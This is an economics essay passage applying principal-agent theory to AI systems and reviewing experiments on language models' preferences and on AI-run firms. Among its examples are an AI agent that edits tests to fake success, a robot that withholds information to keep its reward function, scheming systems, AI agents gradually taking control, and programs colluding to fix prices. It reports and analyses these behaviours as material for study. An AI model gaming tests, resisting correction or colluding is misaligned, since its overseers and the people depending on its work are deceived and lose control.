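Now suppose the agent finds another option that costs the agent 1, always looks like success, and costs the principal 100. For example, an AI agent that is supposed to repair a company's software might change the tests so that they pass, and the faulty software might later destroy the company's records. The principal has never thought of this and offers the usual bonus of 5.

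| What the agent does | Agent's expected gain | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the effort | 2 | 12 |
| Fakes success | 4 | −105 |

The agent fakes success, and fines would not prevent this because the principal never sees a failure to punish. With a payment of 3 for success and a fine of 2 for failure, the agent gets 2 from faking and nothing from honest effort.

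A principal that knew about this option would pay no bonus and settle for 8, since any bonus large enough to produce effort makes faking even more attractive. It would also do better to pay no bonus if it thought there was more than about a 3.4 percent chance that the option existed.

The agent's rent is 4, but the principal loses 105. Most of the loss is damage that benefits nobody, so finding that agents earn modest rents doesn't show that principals' losses are modest.

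A more capable agent can also be more dangerous in this example. Suppose faking success takes skill and would cost a less capable agent 4. That agent would gain only 1 by faking, so it does honest work and the principal gets 12. If the principal replaces it with a more capable agent that can fake success for 1, the principal loses 105. But this result follows from the numbers chosen for the example, which are not evidence about whether real AI systems have such options.

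### What agency models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a study of what we can learn about AI risk from agency theory. They consulted several economists and concluded that the theory provides little evidence either way.

One of their reasons was that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. They thought this mattered most for an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single very powerful system pursues its goal in a way its makers did not foresee. A model in which the principal foresees every action excludes this danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that people ask to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and which does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

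The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which an unaware principal rewards something disastrous. He suggested that economists may pay little attention to such models because the conclusion follows so immediately. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that more such models would help. We need to know which harmful actions AI systems could take and which of those their makers would overlook, but a model has to assume the answers to both questions.

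This may be too pessimistic, because some models of unawareness have less obvious results. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) studied when an agent will tell a principal about possibilities the principal has not considered. Suppose a homeowner thinks a job costs any builder either €10,000 or €12,000. A builder whose cost is €15,000 will explain how the job could cost that much, because otherwise the homeowner will never offer enough. A builder whose cost is €6,000 will say nothing and take a contract meant for a builder with higher costs.

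Francetich and Schipper also found that a builder whose cost is one the homeowner already knows is possible can gain by mentioning a higher possible cost, because the builder then looks cheap by comparison. This always works when there are three possible costs, but it can fail when there are more. The paper is not about AI, but if AI agents acted on similar incentives, they would tell their principals about limitations that justified better terms for the agents, and not about abilities that justified worse ones.

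Another of Carlier and Davidson's reasons was that economists rarely model an agent who is more capable than the principal. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Christiano had commented under Hanson's post that the models treat the principal as infinitely smart too. Hanson answered that some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson linked to search results and three papers, and the commenter replied that none of them fitted the description.

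Economists have since studied principals who know less than their agents in more detail. In a 2021 model by Lei and Zhao, which Francetich and Schipper review, principals who are unaware of more possibilities let the agent choose from a larger set of projects. If people behave like this, they will give AI systems the most freedom where they least understand the risks.

### Does sensitivity to assumptions discredit a theory?

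Carlier and Davidson also complained that agency models are brittle, meaning that small changes in their assumptions can change their results a lot. The constructed model is brittle in this way. If the chance of success without effort is 0.51 instead of 0.4, the bonus has to rise to about 6.9 and the agent's rent is about 3.5. If the chance is 0.52, the principal does better to pay no bonus, and the rent falls to zero.

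Hanson replied that thousands of critics had said the same about economic theory in general, and that the complaint would count equally against any theory in any field. He also denied having called agency theory strong evidence against Christiano. He had said only that the burden of argument lay with people who thought AI was radically different from the cases in the literature.

The example supports Hanson more than it first appears to. The agent's rent drops from 3.5 to zero, but the principal's gain falls only from 10.48 to 10.40. Hanson mainly claimed that principals do not end up much worse off, and in this example that conclusion is stable near the limit.

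It loses this stability once the agent can take an action the principal doesn't know about. If faking success costs the agent 3.1, the agent works honestly and the principal gains 12, but if it costs 2.9, the agent fakes success and the principal loses 105. A critic can object to one false assumption by showing how it changes the answer, without objecting to theory in general. Friedman himself accepted this kind of objection when he said that the formula for a falling ball does not work for a feather.

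Hanson's better answer to the point about unawareness was that real employers constantly overlook things their employees might do, so if models without unawareness explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He concluded that people who worry about AI must either show that unawareness will be much worse with AI or provide the missing models. He added that models can be useful even when their conclusions are obvious, as with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the older scenario requires unawareness on a much larger scale than in ordinary life, and that this counts somewhat against the scenario.

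### Helpers who overthrow their employers

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) answered Hanson's example with real child rulers. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

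Suppose an agent manages a fortune of 100 and could steal it. If the courts would catch the agent with probability 0.8 and impose a penalty worth 150, stealing loses the agent 20 on average. If the probability is only 0.5, stealing gains it 25. A more capable agent may be better at avoiding capture, so the same laws might restrain an ordinary manager but not a very clever one.

A few examples of deposed kings are not enough to show that clever helpers are worse than dull ones. A commenter pointed out that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and suggested comparing how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones. If the rates were similar, a wide gap in understanding between ruler and adviser might not matter much. A closer test of Hanson's claim would compare child rulers who had very able regents with those who had mediocre ones.

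Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was less of a problem than Armstrong did, because people would soon stop using AI systems if they found that they could not enforce agreements with them. This assumes that people would find out in time. In Christiano's scenario, the systems keep their agreements until people can no longer replace them. Christiano returned to this scenario in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humans. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to go back to the old arrangement.

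### Can small rents add up to a loss of control?

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required very large agency rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

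Suppose people own wealth of 100 that grows by 2 percent a year, and AI systems own 1 that grows by 10 percent a year because they save most of what they earn. After 61 years the two groups are equally wealthy. People are more than three times as rich as they were at the start, but they control only half of the total. Agency theory can help explain how AI systems might get their initial wealth, but not what they would do with their share later.

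Hanson had told Christiano that the original essay was plainly about agency failures, not relative wealth. Carlier and Davidson thought this reading reasonable. In any case, Christiano's clarification moves his scenario much closer to the older worry that Hanson had set aside.

Christiano also gave a different account of the child ruler, in which the child has to rely on brilliant advisers once a neighboring king has them. The child gives up more and more influence to these advisers because the competition is too complicated for a child to follow. Hanson asked for a model in which smarter agents leave both competitors worse off.

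*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) offers a model that does part of this. Each firm's AI agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score the owner doesn't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work. The more effort the agents put into their scores, the more likely a breakdown is. A breakdown destroys part of every firm's income but leaves the scores intact.

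Suppose an hour of useful work is worth 10 to an agent, an hour spent on its score is worth 9, and a breakdown would wipe out all of the firm's income. If most agents are doing useful work, the risk of a breakdown is 5 percent. An hour of useful work is then worth 9.5 on average, so each agent keeps working. If most agents are chasing scores, firms want fewer workers, wages fall and useful work becomes more profitable, worth perhaps 11 an hour. But the risk of a breakdown is now 20 percent, so that hour is worth only 8.8 on average, and each agent keeps chasing its score.

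Firms can therefore get stuck in the bad outcome even though each agent gains very little from it. No single owner can prevent it, because one firm's agent hardly affects the overall risk. The model does not show that smarter agents make this more likely, so it only partly meets Hanson's request. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values for such an economy. Their central answers, which are weak evidence about real firms, implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion.

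### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) also used economics to think about AI, but started from incomplete contracts, which do not say what should happen in every circumstance. It argued that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior in training, is incomplete for similar reasons. Its designers cannot think of everything, and covering every case they do think of would take too much work. Engineers also cannot reward qualities that they don't know how to teach, just as courts cannot enforce terms that they cannot check. People who write contracts or reward functions may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to fill them later.

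Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot earns a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person working under a contract that mentions only boxes would walk around it. The contract contains an implied term against breaking things, and someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

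Implied terms can protect the unaware principal in the constructed model. Faking success earns the agent 2 more than honest work does. If the agent expects blame or guilt that outweighs this gain, it does the honest work, even though the principal never thought to forbid faking. This might explain why human employers usually suffer only modest losses despite overlooking so much. In that case, Hanson's evidence about human agents would apply to AI only if AI systems respond to norms in a similar way.

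Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not think engineers could solve this by programming in a list of norms. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical supplies, but still wrong if the patients consider the vase sacred. They wanted AI systems to predict what a community would condemn and weigh that against an action. Today's language models can describe many human norms, but whether they will follow those norms when they could gain by breaking them is a harder question.

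A more capable system might also resist people's attempts to fill the gaps in its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep the old one. People might even have to offer the robot something to accept the change, as a company sometimes has to pay a supplier to accept a new contract.

### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

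In many current systems, one AI agent divides a task among others and combines their results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that agency theory fits these systems because the supervising agent cannot see everything the others have read or worked out, and their goals may conflict with its own. If the supervisor had to read all of that material, delegating would save it little work.

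They use the theory to classify scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. A system that hides its aims until its developers release it resembles the seller of a bad used car, who has information the buyer lacks. One that secretly works against its principal after release resembles an employee who slacks off when nobody is watching. Economists recommend careful screening to deal with hidden information, and monitoring and payment by results to deal with hidden actions.

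Rauba and colleagues expect critics to object that even people are not perfectly rational. They answer that the assumption of perfect rationality fits AI agents better than it fits people, because developers train AI agents to optimize an objective. That is a reason to try the assumption but not to take it for granted, since AI systems trained this way may still lack stable preferences.

Other researchers doubt that incentives are the right tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents can cause the same losses without a conflict of interest. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved, or rely on a seller's web page that its principal would not have trusted. Incentive pay does not address such mistakes, but limits on what an agent can do may still help. For instance, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes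 that an agent should never be able to give another agent more authority than it has itself.

Researchers can test whether incentives work on a particular system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much an AI agent's behavior changes when its contract changes, instead of assuming that it will choose the best response. In an early experiment from 2023, Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the agent's aims conflicted with its principal's. Both models sometimes overrode what the principal wanted. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more when the principal had less information, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will behave more like the agent in the theory.

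### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The dispute over the burden of proof is about method and depends on which past cases people think AI resembles. No experiment can settle it. Hanson compares AI systems to hired help in general, where agents seldom ruin their principals. Carlier and Davidson suggest that guards who killed the rulers they served may be a closer comparison. Both sides could make progress by listing the features they think make delegation dangerous before they look at the cases.

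How much we can learn from a brittle model is also a question of method, but economists can answer it one result at a time. They could give the agent in a standard agency model options the principal doesn't know about, and see whether the principal still gains from hiring the agent under a wide range of assumptions. If the principal usually does, Hanson's inference from the existing models is much more reliable than his critics think.

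Researchers could test whether more capable agents leave a principal worse off by giving the same human supervisor a series of increasingly capable AI agents, on tasks where someone can later check the true result. Hanson would expect the supervisor to do better with each new agent. If unknown actions are the main danger, the supervisor's results should improve until an agent can fake success, and then get worse. The researchers would have to record the worst outcomes as well as the average, since one disaster could outweigh many small gains.

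How tightly an AI system should be restricted may depend on its ability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies this choice for a designer whose AI system can hide its abilities but cannot fake abilities it lacks. If systems become less biased as they become more capable, the designer can safely loosen the limits on those that prove their ability. If moderately capable systems are the most biased, the designer should hold many systems to the same limit and loosen it only for extremely capable ones. The model takes the relation between ability and bias as given, so applying it requires measuring that relation in real systems.

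Christiano's claim about easily measured goals also needs evidence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined these arguments, points out that since the Industrial Revolution people have pursued more of these goals, and more intensely, while life has mostly improved. Christiano expects this to change once people can no longer recognize and fix the failures. One sign of that change would be a widening gap between what organizations report and what independent checks find. For example, a police force might record fewer crimes each year while surveys of victims show no decline.

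## Do AI systems behave like the idealized agent?

The idealized agent describes people badly because their behavior is inconsistent with their aims. It might describe AI systems better, because developers train them to optimize an objective, and enough of this training might produce a system that pursues its aims consistently.

Another reason to expect consistency is that inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose an AI agent buys data storage for a company. It compares suppliers two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of three criteria.

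| Supplier | Price | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

The agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, because A is cheaper and faster. For similar reasons it prefers B to C, and C to A. Suppose the company has a contract with C, and the agent will pay 10 to move to a supplier it prefers. A broker charges 10 to replace C with B, another 10 to replace B with A, and another 10 to replace A with C. The company is back with C and has lost 30, and the broker can start again. Economists call this a money pump.

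Training corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the score, so it may not turn an AI system into an expected-utility maximizer. Many writers on AI risk have concluded that a capable system will become one, because any other kind of agent would waste resources. But if no broker appears during training to exploit the agent's decision rule, training doesn't push the agent to abandon that rule. Similarly, competition can't favor one pricing rule over another while both give the same price.

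### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People who argue this way often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility risks choosing a strategy worse than another available one. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, for example, covers only agents who meet all its conditions, so it doesn't show that an agent who violates one of them will lose anything.

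The condition most in doubt is that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Suppose the storage buyer cannot rank A against B because nobody has told it how much reliability to give up for speed. If A became €100 cheaper, an indifferent buyer would choose it, but this buyer still couldn't decide. It might therefore swap A for B, then swap B back for A at a price €100 higher than before, and lose €100. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, even though no single utility scale describes its preferences.

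A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, looks for such a theorem and gives another counterexample. Suppose a player can either stay out of a game or name a whole number. Naming a number wins €1, or loses €1 million if that number comes up. No particular number is clearly better than staying out, since that number might come up. But there are infinitely many numbers, so whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number must be unlikely enough to be worth naming. A player who cares about average winnings would therefore never stay out.

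One critic replied, in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, that someone could just as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that the theorems earlier writers cite don't meet those writers' own definition of a coherence theorem, which includes the claim about worse strategies. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but Thornley seems right on the substance, because anyone who predicts that AI systems will maximize expected utility has to argue separately that they will be able to compare all their options. Being unable to compare some options may even be useful, since an agent that had no preference about whether people shut it down would have less reason to resist.

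### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models chose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and focused on the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs.

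They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

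Larger models behaved more like the idealized agent. The largest models' choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. The value these models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

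Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always chose the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when the offer was $1,000, so Mazeika and colleagues interpreted always picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders made the utilities fit the answers better.

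But the averaging can hide a money pump. Suppose GPT-4o owns a car and also picks whichever option is listed first when the money is $3,500. A dealer who lists the money first can buy the car for $3,000, then list the car first and sell it back for $3,500. A model that cannot rank the car against either sum has the kind of gap Thornley described but lacks the rule that would protect it.

### Changing the question

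Mazeika and colleagues also reported that GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in that comparison, in both directions, three times each. It again favored some countries when given four possible answers, none of them neutral. When they added a fifth, "No preference", it chose that every time.

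They found similar instability when they asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also compared 600 pairs of cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating clearly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

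Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, with seven languages, spelling mistakes, rephrased questions and different labels, and found that the rankings hardly changed. Both results can be right because most pairs in a list of 500 outcomes are not close. Changes that reverse many of the close choices can therefore leave the overall ranking mostly unchanged.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, either. An employer may sincerely say that he has no preference among applicants from different countries and still favor some when he has to pick one. Asking businessmen how they set prices raises the same problem, because their answers may not match what they do. But if the unequal values appear only in forced choices, we have little reason to use them to predict how the model will behave in other situations.

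### Tests on newer models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose within 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of professional tasks, then start on whatever they chose. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the models that strongly favored the option in one position weakened this to −0.60. On the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model with circular preferences is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is the right view for someone whose agent is dealing with a clever car dealer, who could exploit the inconsistency either way.

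The models also showed preferences that developers had no obvious reason to train. They tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. So even if optimization makes a system consistent, we cannot assume that its preferences match what its training rewarded.

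*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether the remaining circular preferences are just noise. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four subjects. If a model has one ranking and some random error, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

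Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Combining these rankings can produce circular preferences, as combining three criteria did for the storage buyer. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues connect the multiple rankings to the many people with conflicting values whose writing and feedback go into a model. Conflicting values cannot be the whole explanation, because some models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of American cities, where people's values hardly matter. Gemma 4 31B, however, needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas.

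AI systems behave more like the textbook agent when they choose investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios with stated returns and risks. No model picked a portfolio that was worse on both counts, and models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But adding a third portfolio that nobody should want often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, which would not happen if each portfolio had a fixed value to the model. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better with time to reason.

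Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a risk-aversion score of 0.0045. They measured a score of 0.00456 on choices the model had not seen in training. Economists cannot set a manager's risk aversion this way, but if the method works outside simple portfolio problems, people could train AI agents to fit the theory.

An AI model's consistent choices may not predict how hard it works for the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Across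 8,400 pairs of entries, blind judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no more than chance would explain. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time.

Agency theory assumes that how an agent ranks outcomes also determines how hard it works for them, but in this experiment it did not. The models may have had no reason to believe in the sponsor, but they did not completely ignore the prizes. Their work got worse when a win would fund something harmful.

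### AI as a stand-in for people

Some economists instead use the same language models to imitate ordinary people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call such an imitation *Homo silicus*. Economists give *Homo economicus* some money, information and preferences and deduce what he will do. They can give a language model the same things in words and watch what it does.

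One of the five experiments by Horton and colleagues starts from a 1986 survey about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of respondents called this unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100. The left-wing versions always judged the rise to $20 unfair, and the right-wing versions were more tolerant. GPT-4 generally judged larger increases more harshly.

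The original survey might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also tested the model in ten other languages and with new stories, such as one about a bakery that raises its prices before a holiday. They compare the method to theory more than to data, because it suggests how people might behave and researchers still have to check whether they do.

Manning and Horton put this to a much harder test. They started with a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. Someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

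In equilibrium, players randomize so that asking for any amount from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average. For example, 5 percent ask for 20, so asking for 19 earns 19 plus a 5 percent chance of another 20. The equilibrium predicts that 45 percent of players will ask for 17, 18 or 19, but about three quarters of the original players did.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to reason a certain number of steps ahead, and found the mixture of these instructions that best matched the original players. They then checked the mixture on variants of the game, because bad instructions can fit one game perfectly. "Offer between $6 and $9" may match how people share $20, but it is useless when they have $5 to share. Instructions based on personality types sometimes matched one variant and failed on others. In four new games, the mixture cut prediction error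 by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o without special instructions.

For the main test, the researchers generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. They had built the AI agents months earlier. They measured how much probability each method had assigned to the choices people made.

| Rival prediction | Probability the AI agents gave to people's choices, relative to the rival |
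|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy (people reason a few steps ahead) | 1.48 times |
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |

If equilibrium theory gave people's choices a probability of 20 percent, the AI agents would typically have given them about 28 percent. By this measure, equilibrium theory also seems to have outperformed plain GPT-4o and, slightly, a theory designed to be more realistic. Defenders of equilibrium theory can add that people played each game only once, while equilibrium is more plausible for players who have had time to learn.

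The winning method is hard to call a realistic theory. Its instructions include a realistic idea, that people reason a limited number of steps ahead, but the cognitive hierarchy model contains much the same idea and predicted worse. The improvement must therefore come largely from whatever GPT-4o has absorbed about people, which nobody can write down. Friedman would have little reason to object, since the method predicts things nobody had yet observed. Coase, who wanted a theory to be a base for thinking, would find it less useful. An economist can change a rule and see how the simulated players respond, but cannot say why they respond that way or which change would make the method fail. The sampling supports the method's accuracy only for games like those in the set of 883,320.

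The method also has known failures. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the models matched those people's actual answers less closely than people from other countries did.

GPT-4o appears as a realistic person in this work and as an agent with a utility function in Mazeika and colleagues' work. It can behave like either because its behavior depends heavily on its instructions. To predict an AI agent's behavior, an economist therefore needs to know its users' instructions as well as which model it runs on.

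### Players who can read each other's code

Some assumptions that are false of people may be true of software. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 each.

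In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. But cooperation is not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the ordinary game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, so two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

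The cooperation is also not always good for everyone else. Suppose two shops sell the textbook firm's product, and competition would normally push the price down to the cost of 10. Each shop could submit a program that charges 30 if the other program is identical and 10 if it is not. If both do, each earns 400, and a shop that tried to undercut the other would earn nothing, because the other's program would charge 10.

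A program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself is fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. Programmers would rather check whether the other program behaves the same way, but no method can determine that for every pair of programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read the other program's code and estimate what it will do.

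*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. The researchers showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with gibberish.

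An accuracy of 88 percent could be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a reader cooperates with any program it judges to be cooperative, and is right 88 percent of the time. A program that cooperates with this reader earns 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, while one that defects earns 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 = 1.48. Cooperating earns more as long as the reader is right more than about 71 percent of the time, so this version, unlike exact matching, still works when conditions are only close to ideal. However, the 88 percent figure comes from programs that were not written to fool the reader, and ones that were would presumably lower its accuracy.

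Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had another model, Kimi K2, write programs and revise them over ten rounds of play. The programs could read their opponents' code, which they did most in the first round and much less afterward, when they mainly reacted to what the opponent had done. The researchers also simulated which kinds of agent would spread. Both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that maximized their own score took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

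This differs from Tennenholtz's result because each program played the game ten times in a row, and players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate without reading any code. The experiment also used short programs that both sides could read in full. Nobody can read the neural network behind a company's AI agent in this way, and the company might show one program and run another. A closer test would have agents play once against strangers, with and without access to the code their opponent will actually run, to see whether access makes them cooperate more.

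## Would a firm staffed by AI escape the limits of human firms?

An employer can copy a computer program but not a good employee. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, working with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from this difference and imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He assumes these systems can do basically anything a person can do. He presents the essay as loose speculation and is 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

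### From one good worker to a whole firm

Patel's firm pays once to train an AI engineer as good as Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, and then runs a million copies. It can also copy a chief executive or a team that works well together. Google's Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's code.

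The copies then merge what they have learned into a central AI. They can exchange the internal numbers in which a model represents information instead of writing each other reports, so Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The company scales up the roles that matter most by giving them more computing power. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its central AI, which could simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one. The company also distills the central AI into specialized versions, such as a data center operator that understands every component in the building.

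Patel's last step, evolution, comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best company of 50 years ago has not copied itself into every industry. Gwern answered that companies consist of people, who are not interchangeable and cannot be copied, but an AI firm could copy its whole staff and the way they work together.

This would remove one weakness in the argument that competition selects good firms: selection can be very slow. If the better half of an industry could double in size each year relative to the rest, it would reach a 90 percent share in just over three years, instead of the 114 years in the earlier example. But an industry full of copies of last year's most successful firm has few alternatives when conditions change.

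### How large would it grow?

Patel uses Coase's theory that firms exist to save on transaction costs. If AI makes it much cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, the firm should do more of its work itself and buy less from others. Patel asks whether the first fully automated firm would take over the whole economy.

Coase's theory implies larger firms only if AI lowers the cost of managing work by more than it lowers the cost of buying it. Suppose again that the transaction costs of buying a task are 5.20, and that managing the first task in-house costs 1, the second 2, and so on.

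| What AI does | Tasks the firm does itself |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Cuts the cost of managing by three quarters | 20 |
| Cuts the costs of managing and buying by three quarters | 5 |
| Keeps the cost of managing at 1 for every task | All of them |

Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make buying much easier too, by comparing products and checking prices for their users. Patel thinks AI will help more inside the firm, because exact copies communicate so well. But if a carmaker and its supplier both rent the same AI model, their agents are exact copies too. Those agents would still work for different owners, so they would have a reason to hide things from each other.

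For one firm to do everything, its management costs must stay below the cost of buying from other firms, however large it gets. Hadfield and Koh come close to saying that an AI firm's costs might. They doubt that the usual obstacles to growth apply to AI, and they suggest that an AI firm's costs could fall as it grows, because its agents produce training data as they work and every copy benefits from the resulting improvement. They also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which companies can merge or split. As the cost of organizing falls in this model, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate in many industries.

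Hadfield and Koh are more cautious elsewhere in the same chapter. Slow speech and a dislike of work are human problems, but unclear aims and incomplete instructions can arise wherever anyone delegates. Human colleagues fill the gaps with shared norms, and they can return favors. An agent trained only to maximize the number of customers it serves has no reason to spend an hour helping another department, and nothing to offer in return if it needs help itself. Hadfield and Koh ask what kind of record-keeping or money might serve the same purpose among AI agents.

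Patel also sees limits to AI firms. Following Gwern, he says that a company's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. This measure is slow, but it is not biased in the company's favor. A firm that grew too large might keep improving by its internal measures while losing touch with what customers wanted.

He also expects a sharper conflict between managers and shareholders, since the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know roughly nothing. This is a large exception in an argument that otherwise dismisses the principal-agent problem, because the shareholders are the principals whose interests all of the firm's staff are supposed to serve.

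### Copies that agree with each other

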